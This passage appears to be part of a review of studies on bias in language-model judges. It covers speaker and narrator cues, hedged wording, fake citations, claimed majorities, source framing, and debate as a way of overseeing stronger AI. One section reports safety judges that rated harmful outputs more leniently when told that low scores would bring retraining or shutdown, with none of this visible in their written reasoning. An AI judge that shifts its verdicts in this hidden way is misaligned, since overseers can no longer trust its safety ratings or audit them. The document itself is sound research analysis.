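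The perspective-reversal check supports the same conclusion. The researchers swapped the roles so that Speaker 1 judged the poster. The judge models then agreed with Speaker 1 much less, with DDS values of −56.8 for GPT-4o, −65.4 for Qwen, −68.6 for GPT-4o mini and −68.9 for Gemma. If they deferred to speakers in general, they should have agreed more here too.

Rabbani and colleagues take the reversal as support for their design. They argue that the story favours the poster, which makes judges sceptical of a judgment against the poster. However, only one of Speaker 1's two sentences is against the poster. The other defends the poster, and a judge that merely favoured the poster would have no reason to reject it. A judge that took the question to be about who was in the right would tend to say no to Speaker 1 and yes to Speaker 2, whichever sentence the speaker said. This would explain both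 the positive and the negative scores, while general deference to speakers explains only the positive ones.

On this reading, the judges may not be biased. Commenters who read the same story sided with the poster in 250 of the 280 cases, so "Speaker 2 is in the right" is usually a reasonable answer. An experiment would need many quarrels where the poster is in the wrong to show undue sympathy, and this set has only 30. It would also need a question with one meaning, such as whether the sentence "Speaker 1 is overreacting" is true, worded the same way no matter who says the sentence. Until someone runs that test, the very high scores are a warning about how prompts are worded, and only weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that deference grows in realistic conversations.

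### One username replaced by "Me"

Whereas Rabbani and colleagues had removed the first person from their quarrels, Farzi, Dietz and Carton, in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, added it to disputes where the offender was known. The disputes came from Conversations Gone Awry, a collection of discussions between Wikipedia editors in which crowdworkers had marked the personal attacks. They kept only conversations with a single attack, which always came in the last comment. These had two to nine speakers, three on average, so a judge guessing at random would name the attacker 36.1% of the time.

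The judge had one of three tasks. In attack detection, it said whether the conversation ended in a personal attack. In attacker identification, it named the person who made the attack. In blame attribution, it named the person whose behaviour was more problematic. This last task has no official answer, because someone else may have provoked the attacker. Farzi and colleagues therefore counted how often the judge blamed the attacker.

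Each conversation came in several versions. The neutral version used everybody's real username. The others replaced one speaker's username, either the attacker's or another speaker's, with "Me" in front of that speaker's comments and in the list of possible answers. The comments themselves did not change. The experimenters ran each version twice, once with the attack visible and once with the last comment removed. The table gives the percentage of answers that detected the attack or named the attacker.

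| Task | Attack | Real usernames | Attacker is "Me" | Another speaker is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame attribution | Visible | 66.7 | 58.5 | 70.5 |
| Blame attribution | Hidden | 48.2 | 38.3 | 54.8 |
| Attacker identification | Visible | 78.5 | 72.0 | 78.5 |
| Attacker identification | Hidden | 46.3 | 40.0 | 48.5 |
| Attack detection | Visible | 75.8 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Attack detection | Hidden | 29.7 | 29.9 | 29.4 |

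Calling the attacker "Me" reduced blame on the attacker by 8.2 points when the attack was visible and by 9.9 points when it was hidden. In both cases, correct identification fell by a little over 6 points, while detection changed by less than a point.

In cases where the judge had detected a visible attack, Farzi and colleagues found that blame on the attacker still fell from 67.7% to 57.7%, so the judges had not simply overlooked the attack. The hidden condition is harder to interpret because the last comment, which contains the attack, is removed. The judge can only guess who made the attack from the tone of the earlier comments, which leaves little evidence to counter the effect of the narrator's label.

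The paper also reports corruption rates, the share of initially correct verdicts that became incorrect once the attacker was "Me". For blame, these were 26.8% with the attack visible and 40.6% with it hidden. They seem much worse than the net falls of 8 and 10 points because they leave out verdicts that changed from incorrect to correct. In the hidden condition, 48.2% of verdicts had named the attacker, and losing 40.6% of those would be a fall of about 20 points. The net fall was only 9.9 points, so about 10 points' worth of verdicts must have become correct.

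Some of this movement is noise, because the experimenters set the temperature to 0.7. In the hidden version of attack detection, 17.1% of the correct verdicts changed even though "Me" had no effect on the average. So the net falls show the size of the effect better than the corruption rates do.

### Two judges with most of the effect

The averages combine four judges that behaved very differently. This table shows how much the rate of naming the attacker changed, in percentage points, when the attacker was called "Me".

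| Judge | Blame, visible | Blame, hidden | Identification, visible | Identification, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −19.6 | −21.6 | −24.1 | −20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −18.2 | −17.6 | −5.0 | −7.4 |
| Mistral 7B | −3.1 | −6.9 | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −2.1 | −1.0 | +0.8 | +3.0 |

Llama and Qwen account for most of the fall in blame, and Llama for most of the fall in identification. GPT-4.1 mini's changes in blame are about as large as the margins of error on its scores. It was the best of the four at naming a visible attacker, with 86.2% correct under the real usernames. Farzi and colleagues conclude that training choices affect how susceptible a judge is, because the open models are similar in size. But OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.1 mini, so the difference could equally come from its general ability.

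Llama 3.1 8B had become slightly more critical when a claim came from a speaker, and Qwen2.5-7B had the highest average DDS on the nine question sets. Yet both strongly avoided blaming "Me" in the real quarrels. A judge's response to a speaker label evidently does not reliably predict how it will treat a narrator.

### Correct answers by elimination

When a speaker other than the attacker was "Me", blame on the attacker rose by 3.8 points with the attack visible and by 6.6 with it hidden. By sorting the conversations by number of speakers, Farzi and colleagues show that an innocent narrator doesn't help the judge see who was at fault. With the attack visible, attacker identification rose by 13.1 points when there were two speakers but fell by 0.7 when there were six. With the attack hidden, the gain was 16.2 points with two speakers and 1.1 with six.

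When "Me" is innocent in a two-person conversation, a judge that avoids naming "Me" can only name the attacker, so it gets the right answer without needing to understand the quarrel. In the visible two-speaker conversations, judges wrongly accused the innocent "Me" in 21.7% of cases. If every answer named one of the two speakers, judges wrongly accused the same people in about 34.8% of cases when they appeared under their real usernames. The difference is the 13.1-point gain in accuracy, and it comes from the same avoidance that protects a guilty narrator.

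With more speakers, each innocent person gets less of the blame even before anyone is renamed. Suppose a judge names the attacker 78.5% of the time, the average for visible attacks. The other 21.5 points fall on innocent people. If there is only one innocent person, renaming them "Me" can shift at most 21.5 points, all to the attacker. If there are five, each receives about 4.3 points on average, so renaming one can shift at most about that much, and some of it will go to the other four.

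So the gain would shrink in large groups even if the judge avoided blaming "Me" just as strongly there. This weakens Farzi and colleagues' claim that the effect harms verdicts when the narrator is guilty but does little when the narrator is innocent. Their score changes whenever the judge stops blaming a guilty "Me", but when the judge stops blaming an innocent "Me", it changes only if the blame moves to the attacker. A fairer comparison would measure how often the judge accuses the same person under a username and as "Me".

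### "Me" as a name for the judge

The prompt ends with a list of options, such as a username and "Me", followed by the word "Answer:". It doesn't explain who "Me" is. Since the prompt is a message from a user, "Me" most naturally means the user. But the judge writes the answer, and a person who answered "Me" to the question "Who made a personal attack?" would mean themselves. A model might avoid that answer without any sympathy for the user, either because it takes "Me" to be itself or just because "Me" is an unusual way to complete such a list.

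The design does not rule out this possibility, and the results are compatible with it. "Me" made a difference only in the two tasks where it was a possible answer. It had no effect on attack detection, where the options were yes and no. Farzi and colleagues attribute the contrast to how subjective the tasks are, but the experiment can't separate that explanation from the difference in answer options.

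A judge that took "Me" to be itself would probably be lenient toward "Me". In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models rated moral dilemmas on a scale where higher scores meant less blame for the narrator. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick both blamed the narrator less when told to imagine being the narrator, and more when told to imagine being the narrator's opponent. GPT-4o's average score was 2.72 as an outsider, 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the opponent. Llama 4 Maverick's averages were 2.71, 3.83 and 2.28.

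A small change to the prompt would test whether Llama favours the user. The options could have letters, so that the judge answers "B" and never has to write "Me", or the prompt could say that "Me" is the person submitting the conversation. If Llama's 20-point fall remained after both changes, that would be good evidence of favouritism. If it disappeared, that would suggest the fall was mostly due to the awkward answer format.

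Other experiments suggest that point of view matters even without this format. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered 2,939 accounts of everyday dilemmas in 11 ways and asked four models to judge them. Shifting the point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts, compared with 7.5% for superficial edits and a noise floor of 4% to 13%. But in one scenario, 24 of the 26 changed verdicts went against the narrator, from innocent to blameworthy. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models adopted the narrator's view in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person prompts, but in a sample this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

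### Posters who concede or defend themselves

A narrator can also tell the same story apologetically or defiantly. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and commenters vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. A separate language model played the poster and told the story to the tested model in a chat, one short segment at a time, either neutrally, with added self-blame, or with added grievance and justification. The tested model replied as an adviser after each message. The study tested seven open models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

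The experimenters measured the verdict with a multiple-choice question that was not added to the conversation. They recorded the probability the model gave each lettered option, so the model never had to write "Me", and they swapped the order of the options to cancel any preference for a position. The final error, averaged equally over posters who were at fault and posters who were not, was nearly the same for all three styles, with differences within one standard error for every model.

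A balanced error can hide a shift in leniency, as average accuracy did in the comparison of statements and speakers. If a defensive style lowered the probability of "at fault" by 10 points for every poster, the error would rise by 10 points for those who were at fault and fall by 10 for the others, and the balanced error would not change. The null result is therefore evidence that style did not make the models worse at telling the two groups apart, but it doesn't rule out that apologetic or defiant posters received milder verdicts whether or not they were at fault.

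In the same experiment, Samanta and colleagues also gave the models the plain segments with only neutral acknowledgements in between. Compared with this baseline, models that had conversed with the poster gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault. They made larger errors about posters who were at fault and smaller ones about posters who were not, and for most models the balanced error hardly changed. Only Qwen's 14- and 32-billion-parameter models became clearly worse overall. The lean towards the poster was strongest early in the conversation, when the facts were still ambiguous. The larger models reduced it as evidence against the poster arrived, while the smaller ones tended to keep it.

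*BayesBench*'s result on style contradicts the other two experiments less than it seems to, because its setup is different. The poster is the user and talks directly to the model, so the model is not judging as a third party. The wording changes between versions, but the poster tells the story in the first person in all of them, including the one without a conversation, so comparing styles cannot show whether the model favors someone simply for being the narrator. Farzi and colleagues instead changed the narrator and kept the wording of the comments fixed.

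The model's own replies may explain the lean better than the poster's style does, because the model reads them as part of the conversation before giving its verdict. The smallest Llama model told one apologetic poster that they had done nothing wrong, though the forum had found them at fault. Models pushed back against justified self-blame in 6% to 20% of their replies to apologetic posters, and in at most 5% of their replies to the others. They gave defensive posters more one-sided sympathy. A judge that only reads a finished transcript has given no earlier reassurance to stay consistent with.

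## Confident wording, cited authorities and claimed majorities in graded answers

Most of the text that judges grade is just an answer to a question, with no quarrel in it. Any social cue then has to come from the answer's wording or from a note attached to it.

### Hedged and assured answers

Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of confident wording in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* They took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to factual questions, and that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o then wrote two more versions of each answer, one with an assurance such as "I am confident that" and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". The phrases were the 20 assurances and 20 hedges that language models use most often, and human annotators corrected the clumsy insertions. Each judge read the question, a reference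 answer and one version, and judged whether that version was correct. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's answers that each judge marked correct.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, assured | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, assured | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 38.4 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 26.3 | 23.8 |
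| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 11.4 |

Hedging a right answer lowered its chance of acceptance by 19 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 47 with Llama 3 8B. Noise cannot explain GPT-4o's drop, because 19.4% of the right answers went from accepted to rejected and only 0.4% went the other way. On Bing's answers, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by only 6.6 points.

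Most of the change is again a shift in threshold. GPT-4o's criterion on GPT-4's answers moved from −0.27 to 0.29 when the answers contained a hedge. This shift was somewhat larger than the one GPT-4o mini showed when a claim was attributed to a speaker, and in the opposite direction. GPT-4o's sensitivity also fell, from 2.37 to 1.84, but there were only 156 wrong answers, and sensitivity barely changed on Bing's answers.

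Sounding confident did not help. Four of the five judges accepted fewer of GPT-4's right answers when the answers included an assurance, and the fifth, GPT-4 Turbo, accepted the same number. Lee and colleagues found the same ranking, with plain answers first, assured answers second and hedged answers last, when judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to the same instruction. These are the percentages of correct choices.

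| Judge | Both plain | Right one assured, wrong one plain | Right one hedged, wrong one assured | Right one hedged, wrong one plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 67.4 | 52.2 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5 | 83.3 | 75.8 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3 | 70.4 | 63.4 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 90.9 | 90.3 | 88.3 |

A hedged correct answer did better against a wrong answer that sounded certain than against one with neutral wording. Judges of that generation seem to have penalized answers for expressing either confidence or doubt, and penalized doubt more.

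Judges have some defence for marking hedged answers down, because some hedges partly withdraw the answer. One of the inserted phrases was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a strict examiner might treat what follows as no answer at all. A weaker defence is that people who say they are unsure are wrong more often. That would justify treating a hedge as evidence when the judge has to guess, but in the first test the judge had the reference answer.

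Human graders apparently did not read the hedges that way. Lee and colleagues gave 100 of the answers to nine people, three for each version. The graders were 87.3% accurate on both the plain and assured versions and 87.0% accurate on the hedged version, a difference of one verdict in 300. Over all 2,000 answers, GPT-4o's accuracy works out at 89.6% for the plain versions and 79.7% for the hedged ones. A drop that large would probably have shown up in the human sample. But Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell by only about one point, and 100 answers are too few to show that hedging affected people less than it affected that model.

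The penalty for hedging can reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% when GPT-4o's answers contained hedges. Both answers in a pair could be right, so preferring the one without a hedge was not always a mistake. Still, a judge like this would reward models for leaving out their uncertainty, which is a problem for developers who want models to express it.

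### CALM and the problem of repeated verdicts

All five of those judges are from 2024 or earlier. There are also results on current models for citations, majorities and tone, and they build on a benchmark from 2024 called CALM. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, which covers twelve known or suspected biases of LLM judges. Most of its tests are pairwise, and the robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the experimenters add the cue.

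The twelve tests include an authority test, which adds a fake citation to an answer; a bandwagon test, which claims that most people prefer one of the answers; and a sentiment test, which rewrites an answer in an emotional tone. Across six judges, the robustness rate ranged from 66% to 87% for authority, from 61% to 79% for bandwagon and from 65% to 80% for sentiment. Claude 3.5 had the highest rate on the authority test but the lowest on the bandwagon test.

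The judges ran at a temperature of 0.7 and changed 7% to 14% of their verdicts when the inputs for the authority and bandwagon tests were repeated unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts after a fake citation and 85.6% on plain repetition, so most of its changes were noise. Claude 3.5 kept 61.0% of its verdicts after a claimed majority and 91.5% on plain repetition, so the claimed majority had a large effect.

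In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran nine of CALM's tests and made this subtraction their main measure. They call it the excess:

excess = share of verdicts kept on repetition − share of verdicts kept with the cue.

Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, changed about 12 of 100 verdicts when a note claimed a majority for the worse answer, but it also changed about 9 of 100 when the experimenters sent the same prompt twice, so the excess is 3. This excess understates the cue's effect, because a chance change can undo a change that the cue caused. Suppose chance alters 10 verdicts in 100 and the cue alters 20. Chance reverses about 2 of those 20 and alters about 8 of the other 80, so the experimenter counts 26 changes and gets an excess of 16 instead of 20.

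Lukassen and colleagues call the excess a bias only when its whole 95% interval lies above 5 points. They also added a control that CALM lacked, a neutral note identifying one of the two assistants as a software engineer. If that note changed as many verdicts as a claimed majority did, the presence of an extra sentence alone would explain both effects.

### Current language models as judges

The retest covered two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. All seven were instructed to be objective and to ignore the answers' order, length and names. Each wrote a short explanation before giving a verdict. The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts.

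| Judge | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer | Majority for the worse answer | Emotional tone on either answer | Neutral note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 13 | 7 | 15 | 17 | 4 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 12 | 14 | 3 | 30 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 29 | 1 | 38 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 31 | 6 | 29 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 | 35 | 5 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 | 26 | 3 | 35 | 2 |
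| Qwen3.8-27B | 12 | 29 | 6 | 35 | −1 |

The excess does not show the direction of a change, and for citations the direction is surprising. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the worse answer 12 points more often when it carried a citation, but every other judge in the table chose it less often. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a citation lowered the rate of choosing the worse answer by 36 points and the better answer by 32 points. The five current judges had a median accuracy of 67% without citations, 89% with a citation on the worse answer and 31% with one on the better answer.

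A test that puts fake citations only on the worse answer, as CALM's examples do, makes a judge that dislikes citations look more accurate than it is. Lukassen and colleagues also found that most of the citations in CALM's released file belonged to other questions, so they generated new ones.

It is harder to say whether the current judges are wrong to penalize the citations. GPT-4 Turbo invented all of them, and some are absurd. In one item about the stages of a bird's life, the answer "The bird leaves its nest" came with a supporting quotation from Nelson Mandela, dated 1994. A careful human editor would trust such an answer less. The 67% accuracy suggests that the "better" answers in this set are often only slightly better, so a made-up source could reasonably change the verdict. Someone would need to repeat the test with real, relevant citations to show that the penalty is a bias. The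 result still counts against the idea that current judges favor anything that looks like an authority.

People also seem susceptible. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human judges and language models. That contrasts with the nine graders who ignored hedges, but those graders had a reference answer to check against.

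Claimed majorities are closer to a pure social cue, because the sentence "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question" gives no reason for the preference. None of the five current judges counts as biased in this test, but four of them chose the favoured answer 5 to 9 points more often than before. Only GPT-6.1 Sol barely changed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell just short of the rule for counting as biased, with an interval for the excess of 4 to 9 points, while the neutral note had an excess of only 2. Current judges probably still lean slightly towards the claimed majority. The size of that majority made little difference to them, as their median robustness rate fell from 93% at a claimed 60% to 89% at a claimed 90%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 86% to 75%.

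In one published reply, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the claim, said that popularity does not measure accuracy, and chose the better answer. Writing an explanation may help a judge disregard such a claim, although the experiment did not test this.

An emotional tone had the largest effect on most of the judges. In this test, each mathematics or science question had two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten each answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the clearer answer had the emotional tone, the current judges' median accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. When the less clear answer had it, hardly any verdicts changed, because the judges were already rejecting that answer. The excess in the table averages both placements, so it is only about half the effect on the clearer answer.

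But one of the angry versions begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and a reader who wants a helpful explanation has good reason to prefer an answer without it. The rewriting may also have made the explanations harder to follow. The specific rewrite accounted for 90% of the variation in whether the judges changed their verdicts, so some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none. The result could count as evidence about social influence only if the test changed the tone while keeping the explanation equally clear.

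Notes saying that an assistant identified as, for example, Black or female changed no more verdicts than the neutral note did. In 2024, CALM reported a stronger reaction to some of these groups, but it had no neutral note for comparison. The retest shows only that explicitly labeling a machine this way had no more effect than adding a neutral sentence, not that judges treat people from these groups fairly.

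The comparison between judges from 2024 and 2026 depends heavily on which older judge is used. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed claimed majorities and favored answers with citations, and none of the current models behaves like it. GPT-4o already resisted claimed majorities and disfavored answers with citations. Averaged over all the tests, the excess was 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the median current judge, so judges have not improved overall since GPT-4o. The clear exception is the order of the two answers, for which the excess was 37 and 21 in the two older judges and at most 6 in the current ones.

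GPT-4o also did much better under claimed majorities in the retest than in CALM. Its excess was 3 in the retest, while its CALM figures imply about 13. Lukassen and colleagues set its temperature to 0, used 439 items instead of CALM's 150, and alternated the order of the answers, whereas CALM's data always put the better answer first. Any of these changes could have contributed.

### Typed decision models

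A typed decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Most are language models retrained for this purpose. At the median, the eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested cost 37 times less per judgment than current LLM judges and took a sixth of the time, so they may well replace those judges for much routine grading.

| Cue | Median excess of the eight models | Range | Models with a bias |
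|---|---|---|---|
| Citation on the worse answer | 15 | 8 to 18 | 7 |
| Citation on the better answer | 26 | 8 to 38 | 7 |
| Majority for the worse answer | 16 | 3 to 27 | 5 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 29 | 24 to 39 | 8 |
| Neutral note | 4 | 2 to 5 | 0 |

These eight models reacted to citations and tone much as the LLM judges did, and they too judged answers with citations less favorably. But claimed majorities changed many of their verdicts and few of the current LLM judges'. All eight also moved further when the claimed majority was larger. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are retrained versions of Qwen3.8-27B. Under a claimed majority, the original had an excess of 6, and the retrained versions had 26 and 27. The conversion made the model more easily swayed by claimed majorities, but the cause could be the retraining, the form of the request or the missing explanation.

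These models give probabilities, which also reveal shifts that a count of changed verdicts misses. On about a fifth of the prompts, citations, majorities and emotional tone moved the typical model's probability by more than 10 points without changing its verdict. Such a shift matters to an operator who uses the probability as a score, for instance to train another model, but not to one who only needs a winner.

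In most tests, the cues mainly changed verdicts that the model was unsure of. Models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 60%, compared with 3% of those above 90%. A citation or an emotional tone in the better answer overturned even confident verdicts, which fits the suspicion that these two cues alter the judge's assessment of the answer's quality.

### The same opinion from a person in China

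In CALM's tests the cue concerns an answer's support or style. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, a preprint of a study later published in Science Advances, Germani and Spitale (2025) changed only the stated author of each statement. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. The same four then rated their agreement with every statement ten times, once without a source and nine times with one, such as "a person", a person from France, China or the USA, "an LLM" or one of the four models by name.

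When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of rater and writer. Attributing the text to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models, most of all in DeepSeek's, where it fell by 6.2 points over the whole set. On politics and international relations, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

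Attributing statements to a Chinese author did not lower the ratings on every topic, as general distrust of Chinese authors would. It had no visible effect on the environment, and on the war in Gaza DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements from a Chinese author. The models' explanations suggest that they marked down statements that did not fit the views they expected from the author's nationality. DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person in China, explaining that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 gave a plea for universal public health care 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from an American, because it did not match the American system.

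Germani and Spitale conclude that the models adopt the view they expect the stated author to hold and rate the text from that view. If so, the judge is answering a different question, whether the statement suits its author, much as the judges of the Reddit quarrels may have ruled on who was in the right. This is still a serious fault in a judge of content, because an author who disagrees with the majority view at home gets the lowest marks. The statements are opinions with no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether any particular rating was wrong.

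Naming "an LLM" as the source had very little effect, changing the average rating by less than one point in each of the four models compared with naming no source. The same label had a larger effect on GPT-4o mini in Rabbani and colleagues' experiment, where the model judged facts rather than opinions.

### Warnings about what will happen to the author

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told the judge what its verdict would mean for the model that wrote the answer. One version said that low scores would lead to retraining, another that they would lead to permanent shutdown, and a third that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. The baseline instructions mentioned no consequences. Because this cue is in the judge's instructions, not the graded text, the author of an answer cannot add it, and whoever sets up the judge can leave it out.

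Three judges labelled 1,520 responses safe or unsafe under all four sets of instructions. The largest changes were for subtly harmful responses, such as one that described which household chemicals react dangerously without any warning. The table covers 150 such responses to prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. It gives the share that each judge labelled unsafe at baseline and the change in percentage points under each version of the instructions.

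| Judge | Unsafe at baseline | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |

The paper's abstract links its peak figure of 9.8 points to the threat of retraining or shutdown. In its results, that figure comes from the deployment version, and the threats lowered the share by at most 7.1 points on this benchmark. The difference matters for interpreting the judges' leniency. For all three judges, shutdown had a smaller effect than retraining, although a judge that wanted to spare the author should be most lenient when the author faces permanent shutdown. All three also became more lenient in the deployment version, where a harmful model might reach millions of people and a judge that thought about consequences should be stricter.

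Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to avoid conflict. A simpler possibility is that any extra sentence in the instructions moves the threshold a little, as neutral rewording did in Bellibatlu and colleagues' study. Gupta and colleagues' experiment had no equivalent of the neutral note, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The study also doesn't measure how much a judge's rulings vary when the same test is repeated. The paper reports 18,240 judgments, which is exactly three judges times four sets of instructions times 1,520 responses, so each judge ruled only once on each response under each set of instructions. The largest shift, 9.8 points, is about 15 of the 150 responses, and it comes from the only judge that ran at a temperature above zero. The paper's main statistical argument is that 58 of 72 comparisons show leniency or no change, which would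 be very unlikely if either direction were equally probable. But this count treats no change as leniency, even where the judge had called nothing unsafe in the baseline run. The other three sets of instructions are also all compared with the same baseline run, so if that run happened to be strict, all three would look lenient.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for any reference to retraining, shutdown, deployment or stakes. They found none in 4,560 judgments and conclude that checking a judge's reasoning would not reveal the influence. If the influence is real, this is the most worrying result in the paper. However, the reasoning would look the same if the judge had ignored the added sentence and some of its verdicts had changed by chance. Running the baseline a second time would show how much of the shift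 chance could explain.

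## Debates before a judge: when the speakers push back on each other

A judge is less able to take a speaker's word for a claim when a second speaker disputes it. In a debate, two speakers defend different answers to the same question and criticize each other's arguments, and a judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this format in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge who could not answer the question alone could still tell who was right.

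Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single speaker argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The experimenter assigns the answer, and half the time it is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

Assigning the answers separates persuasion from truth, because the same speaker has to argue for right and wrong answers. Let H again be the share of correct claims that the judge accepts, and F the share of incorrect ones. In consultancy,

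accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2

consultant's win rate = (H + F) / 2

A consultant who always convinces the judge has H = F = 1, so the judge is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In a debate between two copies of one model, only one copy can win, so extra persuasiveness changes the judge's accuracy only if it helps one side more than the other.

### Persuasive speakers with a text to quote

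In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested both formats on questions about science-fiction stories. Only the speakers could read the story. They could quote from it, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text. The researchers capped each transcript at 900 words because the judges preferred longer arguments, even when they were worse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

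| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Human | 60 | 78 | 88 |

An accuracy of 54% means H exceeded F by only about 8 points, so the model accepted the consultant's answer nearly as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

To make speakers more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had them write several versions of each argument and used the one that another model, standing in for the judge, preferred. That model did not know the right answer. They then gave each debater two Elo ratings, as in chess, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. If the first rating is d points higher, the judge should be right in

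1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the debates between two copies of that debater. A gap of 200 points gives 76%. The gap grew as debaters became more persuasive, and judges became more accurate. In consultancy the same kind of optimisation lowered accuracy, because it helped consultants more when they were wrong.

The quotations probably explain much of debate's advantage. When speakers could argue but not quote, judges were less accurate in both formats. Judges did much better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so the arguments mostly helped the wrong side. More persuasive debaters also used more verified quotations, so "persuasive" here partly meant better supported. Judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. Khan and colleagues call this sycophancy, but it could just as well be ordinary credulity about evidence.

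The speakers' training may also have helped the judge reach the right answer. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuade better when they argue for what they already believe. A model trained to deceive might not help the judge in these ways.

### Speakers with no hidden evidence

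In most grading, the judge can see all the material and lacks only the ability to assess it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this situation as well. It used nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the speaker and four judges that were equally able or weaker. Debate again beat consultancy throughout. On tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. On the other tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when it judged copies of itself.

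Kenton and colleagues also tested consultants who argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves. The judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen well or badly. Average accuracy can hide this problem, because the consultant was right 84% of the time on tasks without a hidden article. A judge that accepted 90% of its answers regardless of merit would be right on 77% of the questions but catch only a tenth of the consultant's mistakes. When the consultant had an opponent, judges caught more of the mistakes but also rejected more of the right answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as judges of claims about Covid and climate. Correct consultants raised the judges' accuracy and wrong ones lowered it sharply, while debate was more robust.

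Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, neither with a private text, debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges picked an answer before and after reading the debate. These are the percentages of correct answers.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
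|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

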